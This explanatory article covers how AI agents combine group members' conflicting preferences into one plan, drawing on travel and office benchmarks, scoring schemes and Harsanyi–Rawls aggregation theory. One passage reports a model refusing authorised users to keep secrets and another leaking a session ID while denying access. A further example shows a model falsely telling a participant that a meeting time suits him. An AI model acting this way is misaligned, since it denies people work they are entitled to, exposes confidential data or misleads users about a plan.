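# How an AI agent plans for a group whose members want different things

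## The problem of planning for several people at once

An AI agent gathers information, uses tools such as search and booking sites, and produces a plan on someone's behalf. Sometimes it plans for a group, such as friends with a free Saturday or a family that has to agree on a hotel. It then has to combine several people's wishes, which often conflict, into one plan.

Software for this is older than the current AI systems. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheduling site Doodle, where people mark the time slots that suit them and the majority wins, as a very basic recommender for groups. AI companies are still working out their own versions. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot of shared conversations in which friends, family and coworkers could plan and decide things with the chatbot.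 The pilot lasted less than a year, and OpenAI allowed no new group chats from 9 July 2026, according to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Google Labs followed in November 2026 with Tabletop, which *Try Tabletop* (Nurik, 2026) presents as an experiment for building itineraries and polls with other people. *Google's new Tabletop experiment wants to fix the worst part* (Sood, 2026) reports that adults in the United States can join a waitlist for it.

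The research comes from three areas. People who build recommender systems, the software that suggests films or restaurants, have long worked on suggestions for groups. *Group recommender systems for tourism* (Yera, Carballo-Cruz and Maroto-Martos, 2025) reviews 79 articles on tourism alone, covering restaurants, itineraries and destinations. Operations researchers study how to find the most rewarding tour that fits into a fixed number of hours, and *Planning the trip itinerary for tourist groups* (Sylejmani, Dorn and Musliu, 2017) extended this problem from one tourist to several, with individual tastes and social ties between them. These researchers usually start with a finished table of numbers, so they don't have to ask the tourists anything. Agents built on large language models can ask people what they want. *MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025) describes an early example, a system of several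 cooperating language-model agents that collect users' schedules and preferences, draft a plan and revise it after feedback.

Two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, provide much of the evidence on language-model agents. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 650 travel-planning tasks, in each of which one agent shares a group chat with two to six travellers played by a language model. The travellers mostly don't state their wishes until the agent asks, and some of those wishes conflict in 77.4% of the tasks. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Muses-Bench, which tests 26 models in three office scenarios: following the right person when instructions conflict, keeping confidential records from people without clearance, and finding a meeting time. Explicit rules determine the right answer in each scenario, so a high score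 is evidence that a model can apply a given order of priority, but little evidence of how it would settle a difference of taste among equals.

### One score or several

With one user, the agent's goal is clear. How well each possible plan suits that person can be expressed as a number, the individual score, which economists call utility. The agent looks for the plan with the highest score. The search may be very hard, since there are a great many ways to spend a week in Italy, but any two plans are easy to compare, because a plan that scores 8 is better than one that scores 6.

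With a second user, requests can conflict. Lee and colleagues describe a household robot that one family member asks to leave the kitchen counter alone because the caulk is fresh. Another, who doesn't know about the caulk, asks it to put the groceries there. This conflict probably goes away once everybody has the facts, but other conflicts don't. In one of Lee and colleagues' test scenarios, a robot in a care facility gives wake-up calls, helps residents move about and makes deliveries. When requests collide, it serves the residents in alphabetical order of their names. That rule is hard to defend as fair, but without some rule the robot can't decide whom to wake first.

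The plan that best suits a group may not be any member's favourite, so the agent can't just find each person's favourite plan and pick one of them. In *Tour Recommendation for Groups*, Anagnostopoulos, Atassi and colleagues imagine two visitors to Rome, one fond of fountains and the other of churches. Each has an ideal route, but the route that keeps both content is a third one, through places that may be neither visitor's favourites.

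Yang and colleagues call the step from one user to several a "qualitative shift" in the problem, since an action can now help one person and harm another. This difficulty remains even when the agent knows everyone's wishes perfectly. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) gives the example of two people choosing a restaurant, where one place offers the highest combined satisfaction and another leaves the less satisfied diner better off. To choose between them, the agent needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns individual scores into a group choice. The rule usually does this by computing a group score, a single number that the agent tries to make as large as possible. Different rules can pick different restaurants.

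### Models trained on a single user

Developers train today's chat models as if every conversation had only one user. Yang and colleagues trace this assumption through the whole training process, starting with the format of the data. A training conversation normally labels each piece of text with a role: standing instructions for the system, the user's message, or the assistant's reply. Because there is only one user role, the software has to paste messages from two people into a single block under that role, with a name in front of each. A format could give each person a separate role, but none of the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested did.

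The training objectives have the same shape. In the first stage the model learns to reproduce one good reply to one block of text. In a later stage, human raters compare pairs of replies, and developers fit a reward model $r$, a function that gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\right],$$

where $y^+$ is the reply the rater preferred, $y^-$ is the one the rater rejected, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between their rewards into a probability. The fitting pushes the preferred reply's number up and the other one's down. There is only one $r$ for everybody. If one rater likes a reply and another dislikes it, the function has no slot in which to record that two people disagreed, and it learns something like an average taste.

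It is less certain how much this matters in practice, since a model can read the names in front of the messages. The strongest evidence in Yang and colleagues' work comes from a control experiment on meetings. When a single organiser spoke for everyone, with the same participants and constraints, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in all four models they tried. Keeping several speakers distinct therefore does seem to be a large part of the difficulty. The experiment can't show whether one-user training data causes it, because nobody trained a model on multi-user data for comparison.

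### Hard and soft preferences

People's wishes also differ in how strictly a plan must follow them. A hard preference is one that a person says the plan must respect, such as avoiding an allergen or staying within a spending limit. A soft preference makes a plan better or worse for that person but may be traded against other things. *Trip+* (2026), a benchmark for personalised travel planning, treats a budget as a hard limit only if the traveller names a cap, and a program then checks the plan's total cost against it. A budget range that appears only in the traveller's profile doesn't count as a hard limit. Plans earn full, half or no credit on soft preferences, such as a comfortable pace or convenient transport.

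In principle, an agent uses hard preferences to rule out plans and soft preferences to rank the rest. If one of four diners is allergic to peanuts, the agent rejects any plan that serves that diner peanuts, however much the other three would enjoy it.

In practice the distinction gets blurred. Cheng and colleagues sort wishes into four levels: must, prefer, avoid and reject. A plan earns two points for including something a traveller insists on and one for something they would merely like. It loses two points for including something they refuse and one for something they would rather avoid. Leaving out a "must" carries no penalty beyond the points not earned, even though the name suggests a requirement. Two satisfied mild wishes are also enough to cancel out a violated refusal. Scoring this way is defensible because the benchmark holds nearly 63,000 wishes from 2,748 travellers, about 23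 each, and if a single breach failed the whole plan, the score could hardly distinguish a decent itinerary from a terrible one. But a person who says "absolutely not" is not offering a trade-off, so an agent that plans for real people should treat the refusal as a limit.

### Four friends and a free afternoon

For example, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev have one afternoon together and four possible activities. Each has scored every activity from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a better afternoon.

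| Activity | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Boat | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Garden | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Climbing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The table assumes that a 9 from Ana means as much as a 9 from Ben. But people use rating scales differently, and if Ana gives nines freely while Dev rarely does, adding their ratings makes little sense. Du handles this in an experiment on invented users by stipulating that all ratings lie on a common scale from 0 to 10, with the same stated meaning for everyone. The same stipulation applies to the four friends here.

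Before it takes anyone's side, the agent can discard dominated plans. A plan is dominated if some alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Suppose the friends had also considered a bus tour and scored it 6, 6, 6 and 3. All four prefer the boat, so the agent can drop the bus tour.

Ruling out options that are worse for someone and better for no one occasionally leaves few to choose from. Lubos and colleagues give an example in which three people rate four films. Film C gets 5, 4 and 5, which is at least as good for every viewer as film B (3, 4, 4) and better for every viewer than film D (2, 1, 3). That leaves C and film A (4, 5, 2), which stays because the second viewer rates it one point higher than C.

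Among the four friends, Ana, Ben and Chloe all rank the activities in the order of the table, from the museum down to climbing, and Dev ranks them in reverse. Any switch from one activity to another therefore makes Dev better off and the other three worse off, or the other way round. This means no activity is dominated, and the agent can't choose one without weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

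### A weighted sum over permitted plans

Yang and colleagues give a general formula for that weighing. In a slightly simplified notation, an agent with $N$ users gives each action $a$ the group score

$$G(a) = w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a)$$

and looks for the action with the highest $G$ within a permitted set $F$. An action may be proposing a plan or passing on a piece of information. $U_i$ is the individual score of user $i$, which also depends on that user's private information and level of authority. In words: take every permitted action, multiply each person's score for it by that person's weight, add up the results, and choose the action with the largest total.

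The weight $w_i$ determines how much person $i$ counts. If Dev has a weight of 2 and Ana a weight of 1, one extra point for Dev is worth as much as two for Ana. Someone outside the agent sets these weights in advance, and the agent takes them as given.

The permitted set $F$ contains the actions that remain after the agent applies an explicit policy to the information the group shares. Yang and colleagues consider two kinds of rule. Under precedence rules, the agent may not satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone senior. Access rules limit who can learn from the agent what a user has told it in private. Precedence rules hardly matter among friends, but access rules may, since Dev could have a private reason for disliking museums. The permitted set is also the natural place to handle hard preferences. In the meeting scenario of Muses-Bench, any time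 that a required participant can't make is excluded. If Chloe had told the agent that she could not climb, climbing would be excluded in the same way, and Dev's 10 for it would no longer count.

The best choice for the four friends depends on how much weight each one gets. If all four count equally, the museum wins with 28 points to the boat's 25. If the other three stay at 1 and Dev's weight rises, the boat overtakes the museum once Dev's weight passes 2, and climbing overtakes the boat once it passes 2.5.

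The garden never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. To beat the boat, it would need Dev to count for more than twice as much as the other three put together, because Dev scores it one point higher than the boat and the others each score it two points lower. To beat climbing, it would need Dev to count for less than the other three put together, because Dev scores climbing five points higher than the garden and none of the others scores it more than four points lower. Dev's weight can't meet both conditions. Yet the garden isn't dominated, and it is the only activity that nobody scores below 5. Anyone who thinks it a sensible choice therefore has to object to using a weighted sum at all.

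Once the weights in the formula are set, the agent has a single number to maximise, just as it would with one user. For sightseeing tours, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues observe that under the plain sum the group problem reduces to the problem for one visitor. The planner adds up everybody's scores for each church and fountain, then plans for an imaginary tourist who has those totals as tastes. The difference in kind between planning for a group and planning for one person then lies in the step before the computation, where somebody decides that a point for Dev is worth exactly a point for Ana. Planning for one person never requires such a decision, and it can't be derived from the individual scores. Muses-Bench avoids it by fixing the weights in advance, and Yang and colleagues leave the general case to future work.

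The museum would delight three of the friends and spoil the afternoon for Dev. The boat scores two points lower than the museum for each of those three, and still only a 4 for Dev. Everyone would have the same middling time in the garden. Climbing would give Dev a perfect afternoon, but the others would mostly wish they were somewhere else. Which of the four should the agent choose?

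## Finding out what each person wants and how firmly

The agent needs the table of scores to choose between the museum and the boat, but in practice nobody gives it one. Ana may have mentioned liking museums. Dev may have said "I'm not really a museum person", which could mean a score of 4 or a flat refusal, or he may have said nothing. The agent has to turn remarks like these into a record it can compute with, including how firmly each person meant what they said.

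### Four strengths and their points

In GroupTravelBench every traveller has a form with 17 fields. Nine of them apply to the whole trip, such as the budget cap and the means of transport. The other eight, on sights and food, repeat for each city. Most fields belong to one of four strengths, to which Cheng and colleagues attach these points:

| Strength | Typical wording | Plan includes it | Plan leaves it out |
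|---|---|---|---|
| Must | "definitely" | +2 | 0 |
| Prefer | "if possible" | +1 | 0 |
| Avoid | "I'd rather not" | −1 | 0 |
| Reject | "absolutely not" | −2 | 0 |

The remaining fields are caps on spending, sights per day and active hours per day. A plan that breaks a cap loses 2 points, whether it exceeds the budget by ten yuan or by a thousand.

One sample form belongs to a boyfriend on a seven-day trip to Haikou, Sanya and Wanning in southern China. He will spend at most 6,800 yuan, insists on flying and would rather avoid trains. In each city he insists on one sight and refuses one temple by name. His form lists a mild dislike of temples in general only for Wanning, though an agent that had heard about two of the refusals might well guess that he dislikes temples everywhere. Cheng and colleagues made strong wishes about sights always name a particular place and mild ones always name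 a category, because people tend to insist on the Forbidden City but have only a general liking for museums.

The points are lopsided, since a plan loses nothing for missing a "must" and gains nothing for respecting a refusal. Cheng and colleagues reason that fulfilling a wish is a bonus and violating a taboo is a failure. This doesn't affect which plan wins as long as the agent simply adds up everyone's points. Suppose a traveller insists on $m$ things and a plan includes $k$ of them. The benchmark awards $2k$ points. If it deducted 2 points for each missing thing instead, the traveller would get $-2(m-k) = 2k - 2m$. Since $2m$ is the same for every plan, the plans keep their order. The lopsidedness does matter once a rule compares one person's total with another's, because a traveller who lists only refusals could never get above zero, even on a perfect trip.

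### Three tables for each traveller

GroupTravelBench keeps three versions of each traveller's form. The first records what the traveller actually wants, and the language model playing the traveller bases its replies on it. The second records what the agent currently believes the traveller wants. The third is the first with any concessions applied. If a traveller agrees to take the train when asked, the software updates the third version without notifying the agent, which has to infer the change from the reply.

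The scoring needs all three versions. It judges the plan against the version with concessions, so that a plan isn't marked down for denying someone a flight they had given up. It also compares the agent's version with the version with concessions to measure how much the agent found out. This comparison separates an agent that planned badly from one that planned well for people it had misunderstood. The original gives the agent a fixed set of facts to uncover in the conversation, and it is the baseline for measuring how much each traveller gave up. An agent that plans for real people has only its own version, so it can't run this check, but it can read that version back to each person and ask for corrections.

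Recall measures how much the agent found out. It is the share of the true entries that also appear in the agent's version. Numbers have to match exactly, so an agent that notes a cap of 7,000 yuan instead of 6,800 gets no credit. Recall ignores false entries, so an agent that added invented wishes to its notes would lose nothing on this measure, although its plan would probably suffer.

### Filters and weights

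An agent can enforce a refusal with a filter, which removes every plan that violates it before the agent compares scores, or with a weight, which keeps those plans but lowers their scores.

Suppose Dev's score of 1 for the museum is a refusal, and the agent chooses by adding up the four scores. If it treats refusals as a filter, it removes the museum and the boat wins with 25. If it instead subtracts a weight of 2 points for the refusal, the museum falls from 28 to 26 and still wins. The refusal changes the outcome only if the weight exceeds 3 points.

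GroupTravelBench weights wishes and refusals by strength and adds them up. If three travellers would mildly like a Hunan restaurant and a fourth refuses Hunan food, going there earns 3 points and loses 2, so the plan scores higher with the restaurant than without it. A refusal also counts for less as the group grows. In a couple, one person's refusal outweighs the other's mild wish, but in a group of four or more, the others' mild wishes can outweigh the refusal. When one traveller insists on a sight that another refuses, which happens in a third of the tasks, the two cancel out and the points give the agent no guidance.

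This is tolerable for a disliked cuisine, because the fourth traveller can probably find something on the menu and can choose the restaurant the next day. It is not tolerable for an allergy, but the form has no separate place for one. A peanut allergy would be entered as a refused food, with the same 2 points as the boyfriend's distaste for Hunan cooking. With real people, the agent should rule out any option that someone refuses, and should treat the refusal as a weight only after the person has said that it is a matter of taste.

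A large enough weight protects a refusal as well as a filter does, as long as some plan respects that refusal. No total among the four friends can exceed 40, so a weight of 41 would then always protect Dev. If every plan violates a refusal, the filter leaves no plans, and the agent will notice the problem. With a weight, one plan still wins, perhaps a dinner with peanuts, and the agent may present it as if nothing were wrong.

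Say Dev refuses the museum, Ben gets seasick, Ana has bad hay fever and Chloe can't climb. The filters have removed all four activities. The agent should start by looking for a fifth, since there was nothing special about those four. If it finds none, it can work out which objections block which activity. Here each activity faces one objection, so meeting any of them would bring an activity back, and some are easier to meet than others. Ben might be fine on a slow river, but Chloe won't learn to climb by Saturday. The agent should then explain the conflict to the people it affects, who may give way or decide to split up for an hour. It should not ignore whichever objection lowers the plan's score least without telling them. Under GroupTravelBench's instructions, by contrast, the agent has to make any remaining trade-offs itself and deliver a plan.

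A language model may fail to apply a filter that has been described to it. Yang and colleagues print a conversation from Muses-Bench in which six people look for a meeting time. Rupert has system maintenance on Wednesday and can only do 11:00 or 14:00. Oliver offers 11:00 or 13:00. Llama-3-70B, an older model from Meta, then announces a consensus on 10:30 and tells Rupert that it works for him too. It could have asked the other four about 11:00, the one time that suited both Rupert and Oliver. A few lines of code to check the final plan against every hard preference would have caught the mistake.

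### Constraints and preferences in PDDL3

Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that search for sequences of actions, developed a notation for this distinction two decades ago. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) defines a new version of PDDL, the field's standard language for describing planning problems. Gerevini and Long created this version for the fifth International Planning Competition and explained it further in a 2006 paper for the *Workshop on Preferences and Soft Constraints in Planning* at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning.

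In PDDL3, a plan that breaks a constraint is invalid, however good it is otherwise. A preference can never make a plan invalid. The planner counts the number of times $v_j$ that the plan breaks preference $j$, multiplies it by a weight $w_j$, and looks for the valid plan with the lowest cost

$$w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots$$

to which the user can add other costs, such as time or fuel. The competition's organisers, on the IPC-5 website, use the term "soft goals" for goals that a plan should reach but may miss. Constraints and preferences can both cover the whole course of a plan, through words such as "always", "sometime" and "at most once". A peanut allergy would become a constraint that meals are always free of peanuts, and Ana's taste for museums a preference that the group is in one at some time.

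When a user states a preference about a group, the placement of the words "for every tourist" can change how many violations a plan incurs. Suppose the user wants all tourists to see Paris. If this is written as a single preference about the whole group, it adds one violation whether one tourist misses Paris or all of them do, so once one has missed it, taking the others there doesn't lower the count. If the user instead writes a separate preference for each tourist, a plan that leaves out three people adds three violations.

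Gerevini and Long also saw the trouble with using a weight to make one preference always win. As they explain in the ICAPS paper, the weight has to be higher than any cost that could stand against it, and with fuel or time there may be no way to tell how high that is. They get around this by squeezing the other cost into a fixed range. Let $v$ be 1 if the plan breaks the preference and 0 if it doesn't, let $T$ be the plan's total time, and minimise

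$$v + \left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right).$$

For any $T$ of at least 1, the part in brackets is at least 0 and less than 1, so a plan that respects the preference always beats one that doesn't. Time matters only when comparing plans that both respect the preference or both don't.

### Asking, and reading the answers

This notation doesn't help if the agent doesn't know about the allergy. Cheng and colleagues instruct the agent in GroupTravelBench to avoid vague questions such as "Anything else to add?" A good question names the city and the topic, for example by asking which sights in Xi'an a traveller must see or refuses to see, and the most they can spend. The agent may address only one person per message, and it should raise one to three topics and skip what it already knows.

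The agent has to ask such questions because each simulated traveller's opening message reveals only one to three wishes. After that, travellers reveal a wish only if the agent asks about it or if somebody proposes something that breaks a "must" or a "reject". A draft proposal can therefore bring out firm objections that the agent hadn't thought to ask about. It won't bring out mild ones, because a traveller who would merely rather avoid a place doesn't say so unless asked.

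The agent judges how firm a wish is by its wording. Phrases like "cannot exceed" and "bottom line" mark a strong wish, "would rather die" marks a refusal, and "leaning toward" marks a mild wish. This suits the benchmark because the simulated travellers are instructed to match their tone to the strength on the form, and their instructions include many of the same phrases. Real people have no such instructions, so their wording can mislead. "I'd rather not have nuts" may be a polite way to mention a serious allergy, and someone who would "rather die" than see another museum is usually exaggerating. If it matters how firm a wish is, the agent does better to ask what would happen if the plan went against it. "Anything is fine" is just as easy to misread, because a real traveller may say it to be polite, whereas a simulated one says it only when the field on the form is empty.

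People also get tired of answering questions. In *Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning*, Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick treat a question as an action with a penalty, such as for the annoyance it causes, and let the planner work out whether the answer is worth it. The kind of user isn't known in advance, so the planner builds a plan that branches on the answers. It scores the plan by taking the value of what each possible kind of user would get, subtracting the penalties for the actions and questions involved, and adding up the results. A robot tour guide might ask whether a visitor likes the outdoors and choose parks and gardens if the answer is yes. If the answer wouldn't change the tour, the planner leaves the question out.

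An agent can use much the same reasoning to decide what to ask the four friends. If it chooses by the sum of the scores, climbing comes last with 16, so Chloe's ability to climb doesn't affect the plan. The agent should instead ask Dev about the museum, because the choice between the museum and the boat depends on whether Dev dislikes the museum or refuses to go.

Lindsay and colleagues let the agent ask during the task, when the answer becomes relevant, and assume that the answer won't change afterwards. But one of the 12 people who tried MAP, Lee and colleagues' planning system, said that initial preferences are "never set in stone", and another wanted the system to flag the preferences it was unsure about. It would help if an agent recorded, along with the strength of each wish, when the person stated it and how sure the agent is that it understood.

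### How much the agents found out

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the nine models in GroupTravelBench, recovered 64% of the travellers' wishes. The other eight recovered between 18% and 31%. Wishes were harder to recover in larger groups. The best model fell from 76% in groups of two to 57% in groups of six, where the others recovered around 25%.

Talking for longer isn't enough to close the gap. GPT-5.1 averaged 8.9 rounds of conversation, more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 7.3, but found less than half as much. Qwen3.6-Max averaged 2.2 rounds, and the small model Qwen3-30B averaged half a round, so it often planned without asking anybody anything. The limit was 15 to 25 rounds, depending on the difficulty of the task, so they all had rounds left. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well be more thorough.

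An agent can't see a conflict between two people if it knows what only one of them wants, so it misses a larger share of conflicts than of wishes. If it finds each wish with 64% probability, independently of the others, it knows both sides of a conflict about 41% of the time. At 31%, it knows both sides about 10% of the time.

An agent can also overlook wishes that people have already stated. Lee and colleagues gave a single agent based on GPT-4, by now a very old model, 60 written rules about the schedules and preferences of three people. The agent took account of only about half of the rules, and in the worst scenario it resolved roughly 30% of the 12 conflicts, not far from the quarter that the same arithmetic would give. MAP did better in all three scenarios. In MAP, one agent breaks the request into small queries, such as what one person's schedule is, another looks up the answers, and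 a third then starts to plan.

Muses-Bench allows a cleaner comparison. In 108 of its meeting cases, all participants state their availability at the start, and in another 108, they withhold some of it until the agent asks. The agent succeeds if the final time suits everyone who is required to attend.

| Model | Success, full disclosure | Success, partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 85.2% | 75.0% |
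| Gemini-3-Pro | 68.5% | 62.3% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 66.4% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 56.5% |

Having to ask lowers these models' success rates by 6 to 10 percentage points, but most of their failures must have another cause. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 fails in 41% of cases with partial disclosure and in 34% with full disclosure. In a control experiment, having one organiser speak for everybody raised success considerably, but partial disclosure still lowered it by 4 to 17 points in three of the four models that Yang and colleagues tried. The absolute figures are less reliable than the differences. Success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played the participants, so a group of real colleagues might also produce quite different numbers.

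### Wishes told in confidence

GroupTravelBench takes place entirely in one group chat, so when a traveller tells the agent their budget cap, everyone else sees it too. Real people may not want to admit in front of their friends that they can't afford the hotel, so an agent that asks only in public probably won't get the whole truth. The agent could instead ask each person privately, as it does in Muses-Bench, but then it has to keep their answers from the others.

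Yang and colleagues tested whether models can do that in 216 office scenarios. The agent guards a confidential resource, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Other people try to get the contents, sometimes by falsely claiming authorisation, applying pressure or playing a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised people who learn nothing from the agent, and the utility score is the share of authorised people who get what they ask for. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 on privacy but only 60.4 on utility, so it kept secrets partly by refusing authorised people. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 had the opposite problem, with 77.3 on privacy and 97.5 on utility. GLM-5.3 came closest to scoring well on both, with 98.1 on privacy and 92.9 on utility.

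Several models protected privacy less well as the conversation went on. Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. In one of the printed conversations, Claude-3.5-Haiku refuses an unauthorised request for access to a vault, but later reveals a secret session ID from the vault while still maintaining that direct access is forbidden. A planning agent could make the same kind of mistake by declining to repeat what Dev said and then mentioning that museums are ruled out because of Dev.

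These scores are only indirect evidence about friends. An office secret is a string of characters, and the software detects leaks mainly by searching the replies for that string. A preference can leak even if no reply mentions it. Suppose Dev privately refuses the museum, and the agent proposes the boat. Ana, Ben and Chloe know that all three of them would have preferred the museum, so they can work out that Dev objected. A question can also reveal a preference. If the agent asks Ana whether she would accept the boat instead, she learns that somebody has a problem with the museum, and in a group of two she knows who it is.

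The agent can reduce the risk by leaving out options that someone has privately refused before it shows anyone a list, so the museum isn't on it. This stops working if Ana suggests the museum herself, and any honest explanation of the choice makes the secret even harder to keep. In a group of four, the agent can't promise Dev that nobody will guess, and it should tell Dev this before Dev decides how much to say.

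## Rules for combining individual scores into a group score

Even if the four friends' table of scores is correct and nobody refuses anything outright, the agent needs an aggregation rule to choose an activity. Masthoff, in *Group modeling*, compared ten such rules for a television that picks programmes for several viewers, and found that they ranked the same ten programmes quite differently. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, still use six such rules to recommend restaurants to groups, partly because the arithmetic is transparent.

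In the table below, $U_i(a)$ is person $i$'s score for plan $a$, and $t$ is a threshold that somebody has to set.

| Rule | Group score of plan $a$ | Choice for the four friends |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $U_1(a) + \dots + U_N(a)$ | Museum (28) |
| Product | $U_1(a) \times \dots \times U_N(a)$ | Boat (1,372) |
| Least misery | the lowest of the $U_i(a)$ | Garden (5) |
| Most pleasure | the highest of the $U_i(a)$ | Climbing (10) |
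| Average without misery | the sum, leaving out plans that anyone scores below $t$ | Boat (25), with $t = 4$ |
| Approval voting | the number of people who score the plan above $t$ | Museum and boat tie (3), with $t = 5$ |
| Leximin | the lowest score, with ties broken by the second-lowest, and so on | Garden |

The first four rules pick four different activities. The calculations are easy. Du told three language models to apply the sum rule and the least-misery rule to 250 cases where the two rules give different answers, and none of the models made a mistake. Justifying the agent's choice of rule is much harder.

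Most pleasure is a poor rule for a single outing, because climbing would still win if Ana, Ben and Chloe all lowered their scores for it to 0. The two rules with a threshold are more sensible, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. Average without misery, which a gym's music system called MusicFX used in a more complicated form, picks the museum if $t$ is 1, the boat if it is 2, 3 or 4, and the garden if it is 5. If $t$ is higher, no plan is left. Approval voting is supposed to favour moderate options that nobody strongly dislikes. If the friends approve of every plan they score above 4, the garden wins with four votes. If the threshold is 7, the museum wins, and if it is 9, climbing wins with Dev's single vote.

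Leximin fixes a flaw in the least-misery rule. Suppose the friends also consider a concert, which Dev scores 5 and the other three score 8. The garden is now a dominated plan, but least misery gives both plans a 5, so they tie. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest scores, and picks the concert because its 8 beats the garden's 5. An agent meant to protect the worst-off person should therefore use leximin.

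### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The early utilitarians wanted to maximise total happiness, but Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that they hardly explained why one should add people's happiness rather than combine it some other way. The economist John Harsanyi gave a reason in 1955, with a theorem about gambles.

The theorem needs scores of a particular kind, named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which describe how a person chooses between gambles. If Dev's scores are of this kind, the 4 for the boat means that Dev would be just as happy with a one-in-three chance of climbing and a two-in-three chance of the museum, because that gamble is worth

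$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 10 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = 4$$

on average. Greaves sets out three premises:

1. Each person ranks gambles consistently enough to have such scores.
2. The overall ranking, which puts gambles in order from better to worse for the group, is consistent in the same way.
3. If everybody finds one gamble at least as good as another, it ranks at least as high overall, and strictly higher if somebody finds it better.

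It follows that the group score is a weighted sum of the individual scores. Mongin (1994) states a version with a weaker third premise, which only requires two options to tie in the group ranking when every member is indifferent between them. The group score is still a weighted sum, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

The garden shows how the premises work together. Suppose the friends toss a coin between the museum and climbing. On average Ana gets 5, Ben 5.5, Chloe 6 and Dev 5.5, so the toss is at least as good as the garden for everybody and better for three of them. It therefore ranks above the garden by the third premise. A coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes by the second premise, so it can't be better than both the museum and climbing. At least one of them must rank above the garden, which is why the garden never had the highest weighted sum, however much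 Dev counted. The least-misery rule puts the garden above both, so it must violate one of the premises.

Someone who prefers the garden will probably reject the third premise. The friends all have decent prospects before the toss, but afterwards either Dev or the other three will have a bad afternoon, and going to the garden avoids that. Greaves grants that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the premise. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that none of the friends would object to the toss, so an agent that refuses it is protecting them from a risk they are willing to take.

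The theorem also requires the friends to agree on the odds. They agree on the odds of a coin toss, but they may disagree about how likely it is to rain on the boat. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that Harsanyi's results do not extend from known odds to this kind of uncertainty. Showing everyone the same weather forecast would help the friends agree on the chance of rain.

The best-known objection, made by the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that scores based on gambles need not measure how well off people are. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls a worry of this kind "the standard objection". Suppose the friends' ratings measure how good an afternoon is for them, but all four are cautious, so their gambling scores are the logarithms of their ratings. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the agent should then add up the logarithms. With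 equal weights, this ranks the options the same way as multiplying the ratings, so the boat beats the museum.

Greaves replies that Harsanyi was entitled to adopt von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale because there was no settled numerical scale of well-being for it to contradict. This may answer the philosophical objection, but it doesn't help an agent that asked people for a number from 0 to 10, because nobody has checked those numbers against people's choices between gambles.

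Greaves also accepts the criticism that the theorem doesn't show that everyone's weight should be equal. Harsanyi's second argument makes equal weights look natural, at least if the scores share a scale. Applied to the four friends, the argument is about someone who has to choose the activity before learning which friend they will be, with an equal chance of being each. Their expected score is 7 for the museum, 6.25 for the boat, 5 for the garden and 4 for climbing, so they choose the museum.

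None of this helps Dev. Masthoff warns that a person with minority tastes may lose out every time under the sum rule, especially in a large group. If the friends meet every Saturday, the agent could make up for this by favoring Dev's preferences another week, but the sum rule gives it no reason to.

### Rawls and the worst-off person

The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment and reached the opposite conclusion. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people choose the principles of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. Rawls argued that they would accept the difference principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, this principle allows economic inequalities only if they make the least advantaged better off than any alternative economic system would. The underlying idea, which economists call maximin, is the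 same as the least-misery rule.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued against maximin with examples. Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to an excellent one in Chicago. The worst possible outcome of flying is a crash, so maximin forbids the flight, no matter how safe the plane is. In another example, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough medicine for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Maximin gives the medicine to the patient with cancer.

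The friends' case has the same structure. Even if Ana, Ben and Chloe all raised their scores for the boat to 10, the group would still go to the garden under the least-misery rule, because Dev scores it one point higher than the boat.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, said that maximin as a standard of fair distribution is very different from maximin as a rule for taking risks. He gave reasons for the fairness standard that don't depend on the risk rule, so the example of the flight to Chicago doesn't count against that standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, Rawls later said that the risk rule can't justify the difference principle on its own.

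Rawls's answer to the medical example, which Harsanyi quotes in a postscript, was that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and doesn't apply to how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi thought this a hopeless defence, because the same problem comes up when a whole country divides its health budget. He asked at what number of people moral principles are supposed to change. Harsanyi's argument seems stronger, but even if Rawls was right, his answer means he can't be cited in support of applying the least-misery rule to a group of four friends.

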